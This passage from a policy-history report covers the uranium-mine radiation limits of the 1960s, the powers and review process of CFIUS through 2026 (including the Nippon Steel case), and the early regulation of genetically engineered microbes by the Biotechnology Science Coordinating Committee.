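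The service needed the mine owners' permission to enter the mines. In *Begay v. United States*, a lawsuit by Navajo miners and their families, a federal judge found that the service got this permission by deciding not to tell miners about the possible radiation hazard (Copple, 1984). Officials feared that men would quit and interrupt uranium production. George Tutt, a former Navajo miner quoted in *Once Upon a Mine*, had felt lucky to find work within walking distance, but he said nobody told him how it would affect him later.

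In December 1960 the service told a meeting of governors of uranium-producing states that experienced miners were dying of lung cancer at five times the expected rate. Time magazine reported from the meeting that Colorado's governor blamed the federal government. Colorado then hired five more mine inspectors, and several other states began control programmes. By 1966 mines averaging more than 10 WL had almost disappeared, although the council had not yet issued any guidance on mining.

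For the council's analysis, researchers selected 1,981 white miners who had started underground uranium mining before July 1955. The full study group had about 5,000 workers, including Navajo miners. Over the next ten years, 34 of the 1,981 died of lung cancer. At the death rates of white men in the same region, about five deaths would have been expected, or about seven after allowing for how much the miners smoked.

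Men with more than 840 working level months (WLM) of exposure accounted for 24 of the deaths, compared with fewer than two expected from regional rates. The comparison excluded another 15 deaths, mostly because they came too late or because the death certificate gave a different cause. Including those, 12 of the 63 most heavily exposed men had died with lung cancer.

### Three votes to three

The council took up uranium mining in the mid-1960s, and by March 1967 its staff had proposed a limit of 12 working level months (WLM) a year. *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (MacLaury 1998) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. MacLaury was the Labor Department's historian and draws partly on the recollections of its secretary, Willard Wirtz, so his account favours Wirtz.

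On 9 March the staff discussed their proposal with mining companies and unions. The companies said 36 WLM was more feasible, and the unions wanted 4. That morning the Washington Post ran a story about John Morrill, a uranium miner dying of lung cancer, and the federal agencies that had failed for decades to deal with the hazard. Wirtz read it and realised he knew nothing about the problem.

He soon learned that his department already had the power to act. The Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act of 1936 required government suppliers to provide safe and healthful working conditions, and nearly every uranium mine operated under a government contract. This power is hard to reconcile with Judge Copple's finding that no federal agency had a right to enter private mines regulated by the states. The department had even inspected uranium mines from 1959 to 1962, but it stopped when the Bureau of Mines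 withdrew its experts.

Career officials advised Wirtz to leave the matter alone, but he overruled them and arranged joint inspections with the Interior Department. The Labor Department had an enforceable law but few people who understood radiation in mines. Interior's Bureau of Mines had such people and, since 1966, the authority to inspect, but it had not yet set a radiation standard.

The council met on 4 May to choose a limit. Assistant Secretary Esther Peterson, representing Labor, proposed 4 WLM after an 18-month transition. The AEC's representative suggested keeping 12 WLM as the requirement and making 4 a voluntary goal. The members split three to three on both proposals and agreed to meet again in thirty days.

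Wirtz later told Congress that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara personally supported Labor's standard, although McNamara's representative had voted against it. If Labor had taken the question to McNamara before the meeting, Peterson might have won by four votes to two.

Wirtz had expected a deadlock and had prepared an order. The next day he proposed a limit of 3.6 WLM under the Walsh-Healey Act. His department administered the statute, so he did not need another member's vote. This is an unusually pure case of borrowed power, because the member that wanted action also had the legal authority to take it.

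At the Joint Committee's hearings a few days later, Representative Chet Holifield sarcastically congratulated Wirtz on so quickly settling a question that had occupied the committee for twenty years. Senator John Pastore worried that closing mines would harm national security. Wirtz answered that nobody had predicted a uranium shortage. He said that if his limit might close a mine, the question was whether a looser one "will close down a man". The White House science office also urged him to accept a limit of 12 WLM because it thought the data were too weak to support 3.6.

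### From an order to an enforced limit

Wirtz issued his final order on 12 June. It set a limit of 12 WLM immediately and 3.6 from January 1969, although Pearson gives the second figure as 4. The council's own recommendation, published in September, was that no miner should receive more than 12 WLM in any twelve months or 6 in any three, and that mines should keep exposures as far below these limits as practicable. The annual limit matched the council staff's figure from March and was more than three times the limit Wirtz wanted from 1969.

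Many mines did not meet even the looser limit. Between April and August 1967, Bureau of Mines inspectors took readings in 164 mines and found 91 above 1 WL, the highest average that would keep a miner within 12 WLM a year. Twelve were above 10 WL. Wirtz wrote on a memo that enforcement against the bad mines should not wait until inspectors had visited the rest, but for the time being his department only asked operators how they planned to reduce radiation.

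The Johnson administration then raised the stricter limit slightly, to 4 WLM, and postponed it until January 1971. MacLaury dates this decision to the summer of 1967, which is hard to reconcile with the council's September recommendation of 12 WLM. Meanwhile, the Labor Department was losing its authority over the mines because the Walsh-Healey Act applied only to government suppliers. Pearson's chronology dates the end of that authority to 1969, when the AEC's contracts ended.

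Three weeks before the 4 WLM limit was due to begin, President Nixon postponed it for six months of further study. It took effect on 1 July 1971, four years after Wirtz's order. Two days later the government proposed allowing exceptions for individual mines, and in 1972 the Bureau of Mines agreed to permit them.

### How good were the council's reasons?

The council argued that nobody could measure the risk at low exposures. Its data showed a clear association between exposure and lung cancer only above about 1,000 working level months (WLM), and a miner at the recommended limit would need more than eighty years to reach that total. The exposure estimates were also rough. Inspectors had measured some mines less than once a year, miners had recalled their work histories in interviews years later, and many miners had also breathed radon in other kinds of mines.

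In the same analysis, however, miners with between 120 and 359 WLM had five lung cancer deaths, compared with about one expected from regional rates. A miner at the council's limit would enter that range after ten years. The council gave this result little weight because the death rate did not rise steadily across the low-exposure groups, though it acknowledged that chance could explain the uneven pattern. It also said it was prudent to assume some risk at any exposure.

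Later research supports that assumption. *Effects of spatial variation in dose delivery* describes a 1990s joint analysis of 11 studies covering more than 60,000 miners, in which lung cancer risk rose in proportion to radon exposure. *Radon exposure and lung cancer* reports deaths through 2005 among 4,137 Colorado Plateau miners. Among men who had never smoked, those exposed to 400 to 1,000 WLM died of lung cancer at 2.9 times the expected rate.

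Never-smokers with 120 to 400 WLM died at 0.87 times the expected rate, but they were so few that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7. The comparison population probably included smokers, which would hide some of the harm. So the danger began well below 1,000 WLM, but the risk over a career at the council's limit was still hard to measure decades later. Wirtz had also gone beyond the evidence when he claimed that a miner at 3.6 WLM a year was no more likely to get lung cancer than anyone else.

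The council's other concern was cost. It expected uranium mining to employ 2,000 to 5,000 men over the next decade, and some of them would lose their jobs if mines closed. Kerr-McGee, a large mining company, said that meeting 3.6 WLM was impossible and that even 12 WLM would take up to three years. Yet the 1967 inspections found 39 mines already at 0.3 WL or below.

The council's staff asked the companies running 11 of the larger underground mines, which produced more than a fifth of the country's ore, to estimate the cost of cutting the average from 2 WL to 1 WL. The companies estimated an extra $7.5 million over ten years for those mines. The council cautioned that these figures did not apply to the whole industry, and smaller mines could expect to pay more per ton. According to Pearson, a study the AEC commissioned in 1970 put the cost of better ventilation at about 3 percent of the cost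 of mining. Most mines could have afforded that, though perhaps not the weakest.

These costs were a good reason for a transition period, which both Peterson and Wirtz offered, but they don't explain why the council took so long to recommend 12 WLM. In 1960 the American Standards Association, a private body, had recommended a maximum of 1 WL, which amounts to 12 WLM over a year. The council took another seven years to reach that figure, and by then the states had dealt with most of the worst mines.

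Pearson's study of more than 500 Colorado mines suggests that the council's guidance could have done little by itself. She found that the largest reductions in radiation followed inspections and penalties. She also thinks it helped that the industry was shifting toward larger and richer companies, which could better afford ventilation.

Before the stricter limit took effect, Nixon's Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970 abolished the council, as the Federal Register records. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over its authorities, according to a National Academy of Sciences report. The EPA could now recommend radiation limits without first winning a vote among departments, but it still relied on others to apply them in the mines. The Bureau of Mines stopped setting its own radiation standards and announced that it would enforce the EPA's.

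## The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, 1975 to 2026

When members of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) cannot agree about a foreign takeover, they must refer it to the President, who has 15 days to announce a decision. By contrast, when the Federal Radiation Council split three to three over a limit for uranium mines, its members agreed to meet again in thirty days. The CFIUS rule helps explain how a committee that began with little more than a duty to monitor foreign investment came to obtain binding promises from companies. The rest of the explanation is that in 1988 Congress gave the President the power to block takeovers, and in 2007 and 2018 it gave the committee some powers of its own.

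### A duty to monitor

According to Global Insolvency's *CFIUS Review of Foreign Investment in U.S. Industries*, foreign buyers, especially from oil-exporting countries, acquired many more American assets in the 1970s, and Congress began to take an interest. President Gerald Ford responded on 7 May 1975 with Executive Order 11858 (original text in the White House's *Foreign Investment in the United States*, 1975). The order created the committee, with a Treasury official as chair and members from the State, Defense and Commerce departments, along with two White House economic officials. Defense was the only member whose main job was military security, and the Treasury generally wanted foreign investment to continue.

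Ford told the committee to monitor foreign investment, review purchases that might have "major implications for United States national interests", and consider whether the country needed new laws. It could send recommendations to the National Security Council and to a White House economic board. He gave it no power to stop or delay a purchase, and he did not require companies to report purchases to it. The committee met only about ten times between 1975 and 1980.

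The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in October 1986, when the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu offered to buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker with military customers. The United States and Japan were already in a dispute over the chip trade, and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the sale. CFIUS reviewed it, but neither the committee nor President Reagan had a convenient legal way to block it. To use emergency economic powers, Reagan would have had to declare a national emergency over an investment from an ally.

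Fujitsu dropped its bid for Fairchild in March 1987, so it is not known what Reagan would have done. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company, and the sale would only have replaced one foreign owner with another. Publicity and opposition from two cabinet members were enough to stop the sale. A buyer with less business to lose in the United States might have gone ahead.

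Senator James Exon and Representative James Florio wanted the government to be able to block a foreign takeover even if the buyer did not withdraw. Under the Exon-Florio amendment of August 1988, the President may suspend or prohibit a takeover if he finds credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security, and judges that other laws do not give him adequate means to deal with the threat. Congress also barred courts from reviewing these findings (U.S. Code, 2006).

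Congress gave this power to the President, not the committee. In December 1988, Reagan assigned the committee to receive notices from companies, investigate deals and advise him, as the amended text of the National Archives' *Executive Order 11858* (1975) shows. The committee had 30 days to decide whether to investigate a deal and 45 more to finish the investigation. It could close a case without an investigation only if it decided unanimously. If any member disagreed, the chairman had to present both views to the President within 25 days of receiving the notice.

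After 1988, the law let the President end a foreign buyer's deal, and no court would reconsider whether the deal was dangerous. Buyers therefore had to take a referral to him seriously. The committee's power came from the President, whom every member had to obey. Roosevelt had no such law when his Fair Employment Practice Committee referred the southern railroads to him.

### What Congress added in 2007 and 2018

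CFIUS worked largely out of public view until early 2006, when it cleared DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to buy a British port operator. The purchase included terminals at several American ports. Members of both parties in Congress protested, and DP World agreed to sell the American operations.

The Congressional Research Service (2006) described the bills that followed. Some would have prohibited or greatly reduced foreign operation of American ports. One would have established CFIUS by statute, and another would have added the Director of National Intelligence and a new intelligence subcommittee to it. The most drastic would have replaced CFIUS with a Committee for Secure Commerce, chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security rather than the Treasury.

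Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act in July 2007. The Treasury kept the chair, but CFIUS now had a basis in statute, so a President could no longer abolish it by order. The Act required an intelligence analysis of each deal and authorised the committee to negotiate, impose and enforce conditions on companies. After closing each case, senior officials also had to certify to congressional leaders that no national security concern remained unresolved, which gave them a personal reason to take colleagues' doubts seriously.

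President George W. Bush then made it easier for a single member to force an investigation. Under Reagan's rules, if the other members opposed an investigation, the President had to hear the dispute first. *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858* (White House, 2008) let any member force one by telling the chair that a deal threatened national security and that the threat had not been addressed. Disputes would reach the President only if the investigation did not settle them.

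By 2018 many members of Congress were worried that foreign investors, particularly from China, could get access to American technology by buying a small stake in a company without taking control of it. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended the committee's authority to some of these stakes, and to land near ports and military bases. It made filing mandatory for certain deals and required the committee to look for deals that nobody had reported. It also let the committee suspend a pending deal during a review.

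Strictly speaking, CFIUS no longer belongs among bodies without enforcement power, because the U.S. Code now allows it to suspend deals temporarily, impose conditions on them, and penalise companies that break the conditions or fail to make a mandatory filing. But only the President can prohibit a deal permanently, and companies bargain with the committee largely because it can refer their deals to him.

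### How a review works

The committee now has nine voting members: the departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and two White House offices, the US Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Agriculture Department joins for deals involving farmland or food.

A company usually begins with a notice, a full filing about the buyer, the target and the terms of the deal. It can instead send a declaration of about five pages, to which the committee must respond within 30 days. Most filings are voluntary. Companies make them because a cleared deal receives a "safe harbor", meaning that the committee and the President will not reopen it unless, for instance, the companies gave false information or seriously broke an agreement. If the companies do not file, CFIUS can open a review later, even after the purchase, and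 the President can order the buyer to sell.

The committee has 45 days from the day it accepts a notice to complete its first review. The Director of National Intelligence normally supplies an analysis of the threat the buyer poses within the first 30 days. The Director is a nonvoting member, and Congress gave the position no policy role on the committee beyond providing analysis. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had a vote on the radiation council.

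Meanwhile the Treasury names one or more lead agencies to handle the case. The Treasury usually shares the work with a department that knows the business, so Defense might co-lead the review of a company that makes missile parts. If the co-lead wants to impose conditions, Bush's order requires it first to describe in writing the measures it considers necessary and the risk, including what the buyer might do, what makes the American business vulnerable, and how serious the consequences would be. The committee must approve the measures before the lead agency negotiates them with the companies. Other members may make their own inquiries, but they can communicate with the companies only through the lead agency or in its presence. If there is no lead agency yet, the chair takes its place. This makes it harder for companies to play one department off against another, or for one department to make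 private demands.

If a concern remains after the first 45 days, the committee opens an investigation that can last another 45. The chair can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The committee must also investigate purchases by foreign governments, and some purchases of critical infrastructure, unless the Treasury and the lead agency jointly determine that the deal will not harm national security.

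Members then try to reach consensus. A member who sees an unresolved national security concern must recommend that the committee suspend the deal, seek conditions or refer it to the President, and must contribute to a risk analysis. If members still disagree, those who support an alternative must justify it in writing. Officials can escalate the dispute through assistant secretaries and deputy secretaries to the heads of departments. The committee must go to the President if it wants him to block the deal or cannot agree on whether to recommend blocking it. It may also ask him to decide.

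The committee clears deals by consensus, so a single determined member can stop it from clearing one. The President can still allow the deal, however, and the objecting member will have to defend a written analysis in front of him. A department with a weak case therefore has a reason to settle before then, as do departments that want the deal to go through but would rather not take up the President's time.

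The President has 15 days to announce his decision. If he prohibits the deal, he can have the Attorney General ask a federal court to enforce the order, including by making the buyer sell what it has already bought. The process can take up to 120 days (45 + 45 + 15 + 15), although the clocks stop when the government runs out of funding and start over if the companies withdraw and refile.

### Why companies accept conditions

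Presidents have very rarely had to decide on a deal. Between 2016 and 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices of deals within the committee's jurisdiction, according to the CFIUS annual report for 2025, released in August 2026. Presidents issued nine decisions on them, or about one for every 250. Yet companies withdrew 555 notices over the same period, nearly a quarter of the total.

The table covers the most recent years. Its figures for agreements and site visits come from National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*, and the rest come from the committee.

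| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices filed | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Investigations | 128 | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Presidential decisions | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mitigation agreements and conditions monitored | 246 | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits to check compliance | – | 79 | 40 |

Companies also filed 140 of the shorter declarations in 2025. The committee cleared 92 of these and asked for a full notice in another 36.

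Companies often withdraw a notice because they need more time to bargain. They need the committee's permission, and it can set a date for refiling and impose temporary protections until then. In most of the 2025 cases, the committee had told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and they withdrew to consider the committee's terms. They refiled in 51 of the 61 cases. Buyers from China filed the most notices that year, 33, but those notices covered fewer separate deals than the notices from buyers in Japan, the United Arab Emirates or Canada, which suggests that Chinese buyers had to refile more often.

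In the remaining ten cases, the companies abandoned the deal. In three of these, they gave commercial reasons. In the other seven, either the committee could find no conditions that would solve the problem or the companies refused the conditions it proposed. The committee thus ended at least seven deals without a presidential order, compared with two that the President prohibited.

The companies have good reasons to settle. A prohibition is permanent unless a President reverses it, and the courts will not review the President's judgement of the danger. The President must also announce it publicly, whereas the committee keeps its cases confidential. Even a deal that the President might eventually allow can fall through during the wait, because the buyer's loans may expire or the sellers may have other offers. Companies can usually see a block coming and withdraw first, so the rarity of presidential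 blocks is poor evidence that the threat of one is weak.

Most companies would prefer a mitigation agreement, a contract in which they accept conditions so that the government will not block the deal. Like Team Telecom's agreements, some of those signed in 2025 controlled where a company kept its data and who sat on its board. Others restricted who could see certain technology, or required the company to warn the government before discontinuing a product that federal agencies bought. The lead agency checks compliance through reports, outside auditors and visits to the company. Because an agreement gives an agency continuing access to the business, the agency can accept a sale that it would otherwise oppose.

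The method works because the buyer wants an approval that the government can withhold. A government that copied CFIUS for another purpose, as some people propose for advanced AI, would need an approval to grant or withhold that companies valued as much.

Enforcement after a deal closes is more modest. In 2024 the committee imposed five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. It also disclosed that year that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking the agreement it signed when it merged with Sprint. For 2025 the committee reported two formal findings that companies had failed to make mandatory filings, but it listed no fines. It made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements and conditions in force.

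The committee also identified thousands of deals in 2025 that companies might have needed to report. It looked closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. A foreign buyer that does not file may well escape attention, but it gives up the safe harbor.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel, based in Pittsburgh, for about $14.1 billion. The United Steelworkers union objected, and the sale became an issue in a presidential election in which both parties were competing for Pennsylvania. President Joe Biden and Donald Trump, who was running to replace him, both took public positions before the committee finished its review. Trump promised to block the sale, and Biden then said in March 2024 that U.S. Steel should remain in American hands.

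The companies withdrew their notice and refiled it in September, which moved the decision past the election. Committee officials worried that Nippon Steel might cut production at American mills and leave the country short of steel. The company offered commitments on output and investment, but the members could not reach consensus on whether these would be enough, and they told Biden so on 23 December. He blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025, four days before his deadline.

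The escalation rule worked as Congress and Bush had designed it to. The members disagreed, and at the deadline the decision went to Biden, who had to announce and defend it. Without the rule, the objecting members could have held up the purchase indefinitely, or the others could have let it through. But because the committee had made no recommendation, Biden could do what he had said he would do nine months earlier without overruling his own officials.

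The companies sued, arguing that Biden had made his decision for political reasons and that the review had been a sham. In April Trump, by then President, told the committee to conduct a new review of the purchase. On 13 June he amended Biden's order to allow the sale if the companies signed a national security agreement, and they completed it a few days later. The CFIUS report records the agreement without naming the companies. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, up from about $2.7 billion before Biden blocked the sale. The government also received a "golden share", which lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters.

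The case shows that the result depended on who was President, since the steel mills and the Japanese buyer had hardly changed in the five months between the two decisions. It is less clear whether Biden's block helped the government get better terms. It may have, since Nippon Steel improved its offer considerably afterwards, but Biden had not presented the block as a bargaining move, and the company was also negotiating with a new President who wanted to announce large investments.

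### What the government must tell a company

Although Congress barred courts from reviewing the President's findings, Ralls Corporation, a small company owned by two Chinese nationals, won a limited right to contest the process. In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, at sites in or near airspace that the Navy used for training. The committee ordered Ralls to stop work, and on 28 September President Obama prohibited the purchase.

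Ralls sued, and a district court ruled against it, holding that the President's order had made the claims against the committee's order moot (Skadden, 2014). On 15 July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision. It held that although courts could not review the President's action, Ralls could still claim that the government had taken its property without due process of law, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The company was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, according to the law firm alert *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014). No appeals court had previously required the government to show a company any of its evidence in such a review (Squire Patton Boggs, 2014).

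The court did not question the President's judgement about national security. A company can learn the unclassified reasons and answer them, but it still cannot see classified evidence or ask a court to decide that the President was wrong about the danger. Ralls also had property to lose, because it had already bought the wind farm companies. Its argument is weaker for a buyer that files before completing its purchase, as most do. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

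Congress later sent all such challenges directly to the same appeals court. The judges can examine classified evidence in private, without showing it to the company. So a company that has lost may get an independent review of the government's procedure, but not of its assessment of the risk.

### Team Telecom's missing deadlines

Team Telecom, which advises the FCC on foreign ownership, worked for years without deadlines. A foreign buyer can often complete a purchase without CFIUS approval, at its own risk, but an applicant for an FCC licence had to wait for Team Telecom's review. Delay did the security agencies little harm but could ruin the applicant's plans.

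Some applicants waited for years. China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned company, applied in 2011 for permission to carry calls between the United States and other countries. In 2018 the agencies recommended that the FCC refuse, and in 2019 it did. The refusal may well have been right, but companies that eventually got approval also faced long waits with no set date for an answer.

In April 2020 President Trump tried to fix this with Executive Order 13913. It turned the informal group into a committee chaired by the Attorney General, with the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security as members. The committee has 120 days for an initial review and up to 90 more for a second assessment of difficult cases. But the 120 days begin only when the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions, so officials who need more time can ask more questions before the review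 period starts.

Trump's order left the final decision on a licence with the FCC, which usually follows Team Telecom's advice. In 2021, for example, it revoked China Telecom's American licence after the agencies recommended it. But Team Telecom cannot overrule the commissioners if they disagree. CFIUS similarly depends on the President, who appoints the heads of its member departments and is easier for them to reach.

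### Secrecy, politics and delay

CFIUS must keep confidential almost everything that companies give it, including the fact that they have filed. Its annual report contains detailed statistics but does not name the seven deals that companies abandoned in 2025 over security concerns. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those deals were dangerous or whether the committee would have treated a similar buyer the same way.

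Some of this secrecy is justified, because companies hand over trade secrets and business plans, and the intelligence agencies have sources to protect. Congressional leaders receive certified reports on completed cases and can request classified briefings, which let Congress question individual decisions. But the briefings don't help companies learn from earlier cases before making an offer.

Political use of the process is harder to defend against. The law does not define "national security" tightly, and the President may consider the country's long-term need for resources and its domestic production as well as weapons and spying. This breadth lets the committee address risks that Congress did not foresee, but it also lets a President protect a popular company or reward an ally. The written analyses and the separate intelligence assessment make it harder for the committee's members to invent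 a risk, but these documents can't prevent a President from deciding for other reasons, as the companies in the U.S. Steel case accused Biden of doing. The courts have little power to find out whether a President has done so.

In 2025 the committee cleared 67 percent of all cases in the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when funding lapses had stopped the clocks. Notices that closed after an investigation took an average of 83 days in total. Companies that refiled waited longer, because each new notice starts another review.

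Three lapses in government funding between October 2025 and April 2026 made this worse by suspending the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days in total. The longest, from 14 February to 30 April, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security but still suspended the deadlines for every pending case. A budget dispute about one member department could therefore delay a purchase in which that department had no interest.

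The second Trump administration has tried to speed up reviews for investors it trusts. In February 2025 Trump issued his America First Investment Policy, which promised a fast track for investment from allies. The Treasury then began a pilot programme in which frequent investors give it detailed information about themselves before they propose a deal. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible, expects the full programme to start in early 2027 but said it would not "formally change the timetable", according to The National's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026). The Treasury has also created an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to examine investments, so it should depend less on other departments for technical advice.

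The same policy aims to rely less on mitigation agreements. The committee cleared 15 notices with such an agreement in 2025, about 7 percent of the total. National Law Review puts the share at 23 percent in 2022 and 21 percent in 2023, although those earlier figures may count refiled notices slightly differently. The law firm report *CFIUS at 50* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026), however, puts mitigation at 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Its 2025 figure also includes temporary measures and conditions on deals that companies were abandoning. More companies abandoned deals for security reasons in 2025, so the committee is not becoming more lenient overall, whichever figure is used.

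The number of site visits fell by almost half in 2025, while the number of agreements and conditions in force fell by only 3 percent, to 234 at the end of the year. Fewer agreements would leave the agencies with fewer companies to supervise, and long agreements can burden a business after the original danger has passed.

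## The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, 1985 to 1990

Unlike CFIUS, the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee had no deadline after which a dispute went to the President. Its members disagreed for years about which genetically engineered microbes the government needed to review, which delayed the EPA's rule on the subject. The EPA issued the final rule in 1997, more than seven years after the committee disbanded.

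### From the laboratory to the field

In 1973, soon after scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a group of them wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about the possible risks, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued safety guidelines a few years later. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow them, while companies could choose whether to. The guidelines mostly dealt with keeping engineered organisms inside a laboratory.

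By the early 1980s some scientists wanted to release genetically engineered organisms outdoors. Researchers at the University of California had removed a gene from a bacterium that helps frost form on leaves, and hoped that spraying the altered "ice-minus" version on crops would protect them from the cold. NIH approved a field test. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group, sued, arguing that NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test. The EPA then approved a similar experiment by a private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, but the company turned out to have already tested the microbe illegally on the roof of its headquarters. The first lawful outdoor test took place in 1987.

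The Reagan administration had formed a working group on biotechnology in spring 1984, while the lawsuit was under way. It wanted to protect health and the environment without holding back what it called "an infant industry". The administration set out its approach in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, which Reagan approved in June 1986.

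### Old laws for a new technology

The working group relied on existing laws, reasoning that they would protect the public sooner than a new statute could and that no single statute seemed to suit products as different as vaccines, crops and bacteria that break down waste. The framework therefore assigned each product to an agency based mainly on how the product would be used. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated drugs, medical devices and most foods. The Department of Agriculture regulated plants, animals and plant pests. The EPA regulated microbes used as pesticides, along with most microbes for industrial and environmental uses, such as mining metal or cleaning up pollution. When a product fell under two agencies, the framework usually named one as the lead.

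This worked best for the FDA, which already reviewed drugs one by one and said it needed no new procedures. Jurisdiction was less clear elsewhere. *Regulating Science* (Fogleman 1987) describes how the company Agracetus sent a proposed experiment to the Department of Agriculture, hoping for a faster answer, while an NIH committee was still considering it. Fogleman also thought it was a mistake to move the review of field tests from NIH, which had the most experience with them, to agencies like the EPA that were used to regulating products.

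The Foundation on Economic Trends sued again, claiming that the framework rested on faulty science. In December 1986 a judge dismissed the case because the framework was a policy statement, not a regulation. By avoiding the slow process of making law, the administration had also left its critics little to challenge in court.

### A committee that could only advise

The White House originally planned to put a biotechnology board inside the Department of Health and Human Services, the parent department of both NIH and the FDA. Critics complained that the board would compete with NIH's own advisory committee and make federal policy look biased towards the department, according to *Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee Established*, a report in the trade newsletter the Pink Sheet. *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution* (Hoffmann, 1989) adds that the planned board would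 have had powers to supervise and review, both of which the committee that replaced it lacked.

The White House set up the committee on 31 October 1985 under its Office of Science and Technology Policy. The members were senior officials from Health and Human Services, Agriculture, the EPA and the National Science Foundation. Their job was to keep the agencies' scientific policies and reviews consistent. Each member signed a memorandum promising to abide by the committee's recommendations, but the committee could not penalise anyone who broke the promise, or issue or cancel an agency's rule.

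Some members of Congress complained that the committee lacked the authority to settle disputes. But the Pink Sheet's *Biotechnology Good Manufacturing and Laboratory Practice Guidelines* reported that a bill to establish the committee by statute would have barred it from approving, disapproving or delaying an agency's regulatory decisions. The ban on delay would soon have helped the EPA.

### What makes a microbe new

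Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a "new" chemical substance. If the EPA takes no action in that time, production can begin. The EPA decided that microbes were chemical substances, a reading that Fogleman and others questioned. Congress had written the act with industrial chemicals in mind, and the act gave the EPA little guidance on when a bacterium was new.

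In 1984 the EPA proposed to count a microbe as new if its makers had intervened significantly in its genetics, which would have covered anything produced with certain techniques. The committee devised a narrower test, which the EPA adopted in 1986. A microbe was new if it was "intergeneric", meaning that someone had deliberately combined genetic material from different genera. A genus is a group of closely related species, so dogs and wolves belong to one genus and domestic cats to another. The committee exempted transfers of DNA that only switches other genes on and off. It also defined pathogens, the microbes that cause disease, separately so that agencies could review those too.

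The EPA argued that mixing genes from different genera was likely to produce new combinations of traits, and that nobody could be sure how these would behave outdoors. As a measure of danger, though, the test was crude. A company that moved a harmless gene between two harmless bacteria had to notify the EPA if they belonged to different genera. A company that deleted or rearranged a bacterium's own genes did not have to, unless the bacterium was a pathogen. The ice-minus bacterium, which had caused so much alarm, was not intergeneric at all. (The EPA could review it anyway because it counted as a pesticide.)

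The definition largely determined how many products the government would review, much as a capability threshold now determines how many AI models are tested. Every agency on the committee therefore had a stake in it, including those that funded biotechnology research and wanted it to move quickly.

### The chairman's departure

The committee's first chairman was David Kingsbury, an assistant director of the National Science Foundation and the framework's main architect. In autumn 1987, reports linked him to several subsidiaries of Porton International, a British biotechnology company. The Justice Department opened an investigation at the request of a congressional committee, according to The Scientist's *2 US Agencies Tighten Conflict of Interest Rules*. The allegation was damaging even without proof, because the committee Kingsbury chaired was helping decide how strictly the government would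 regulate biotechnology companies.

William Graham, the President's science adviser, forced Kingsbury out that October. The Scientist reported that this appeared unrelated to the criminal investigation. Baskin explained in *Graham Shakes Up U.S. Biotech Panel* that Graham wanted a group more directly under his control. Graham told the magazine that the committee "has been suspended". Suspending it was easy because its charter would expire on 31 October unless he renewed it.

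But the committee survived. The Scientist's *White House Forms Life Sciences Panel* reported that NIH director James Wyngaarden became chairman, and that a new committee with a broader remit would work alongside it. The National Science Foundation's own investigation cleared Kingsbury. White House science officials still made the foundation withdraw his name from the guest list for an international biotechnology meeting, according to The Scientist's *Government Briefs*.

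The damage from the allegations is hard to separate from the damage from Graham's reorganisation, because the two happened within a few weeks of each other. Agencies could also see that one White House official could shut the committee down. But the scandal does not explain the deadlock that followed, because the committee kept objecting to the EPA's plans after Kingsbury left.

### The EPA's drafts

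The 1986 policy took effect immediately for new microbes that companies were making for sale. The EPA also wanted to review outdoor experiments, but the act exempted small quantities of a substance made only for research. That exemption makes sense for chemicals, but a small quantity of bacteria can multiply. The EPA had to issue a rule to narrow the exemption for microbes, and until then it could only ask researchers to comply.

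The EPA sent a draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in May 1988. OMB, the White House office that prepares the President's budget, had reviewed agencies' regulations since 1981 under an executive order, and an agency generally could not publish a regulation until OMB finished its review. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, relies largely on EPA officials for its account of what happened next.

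The committee objected that the draft covered too many microbes. It wanted the EPA to regulate organisms by their risk rather than by how they were made. This was a reasonable criticism of the intergeneric test, but the committee had written that test itself two years earlier. The EPA replied that nobody could reliably predict which combinations of traits would be dangerous, and in July it urged OMB to clear the draft. The committee kept its position but did not say how the EPA should identify the risky microbes.

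In September the EPA tried again with a revised draft. It kept the definition and added a legal argument that Congress had required companies to give notice of any new substance, even one not shown to be risky, so that the EPA could find out whether it was. The EPA expected most microbes to pass without restrictions or requests for more information. The committee still found the draft too concerned with process.

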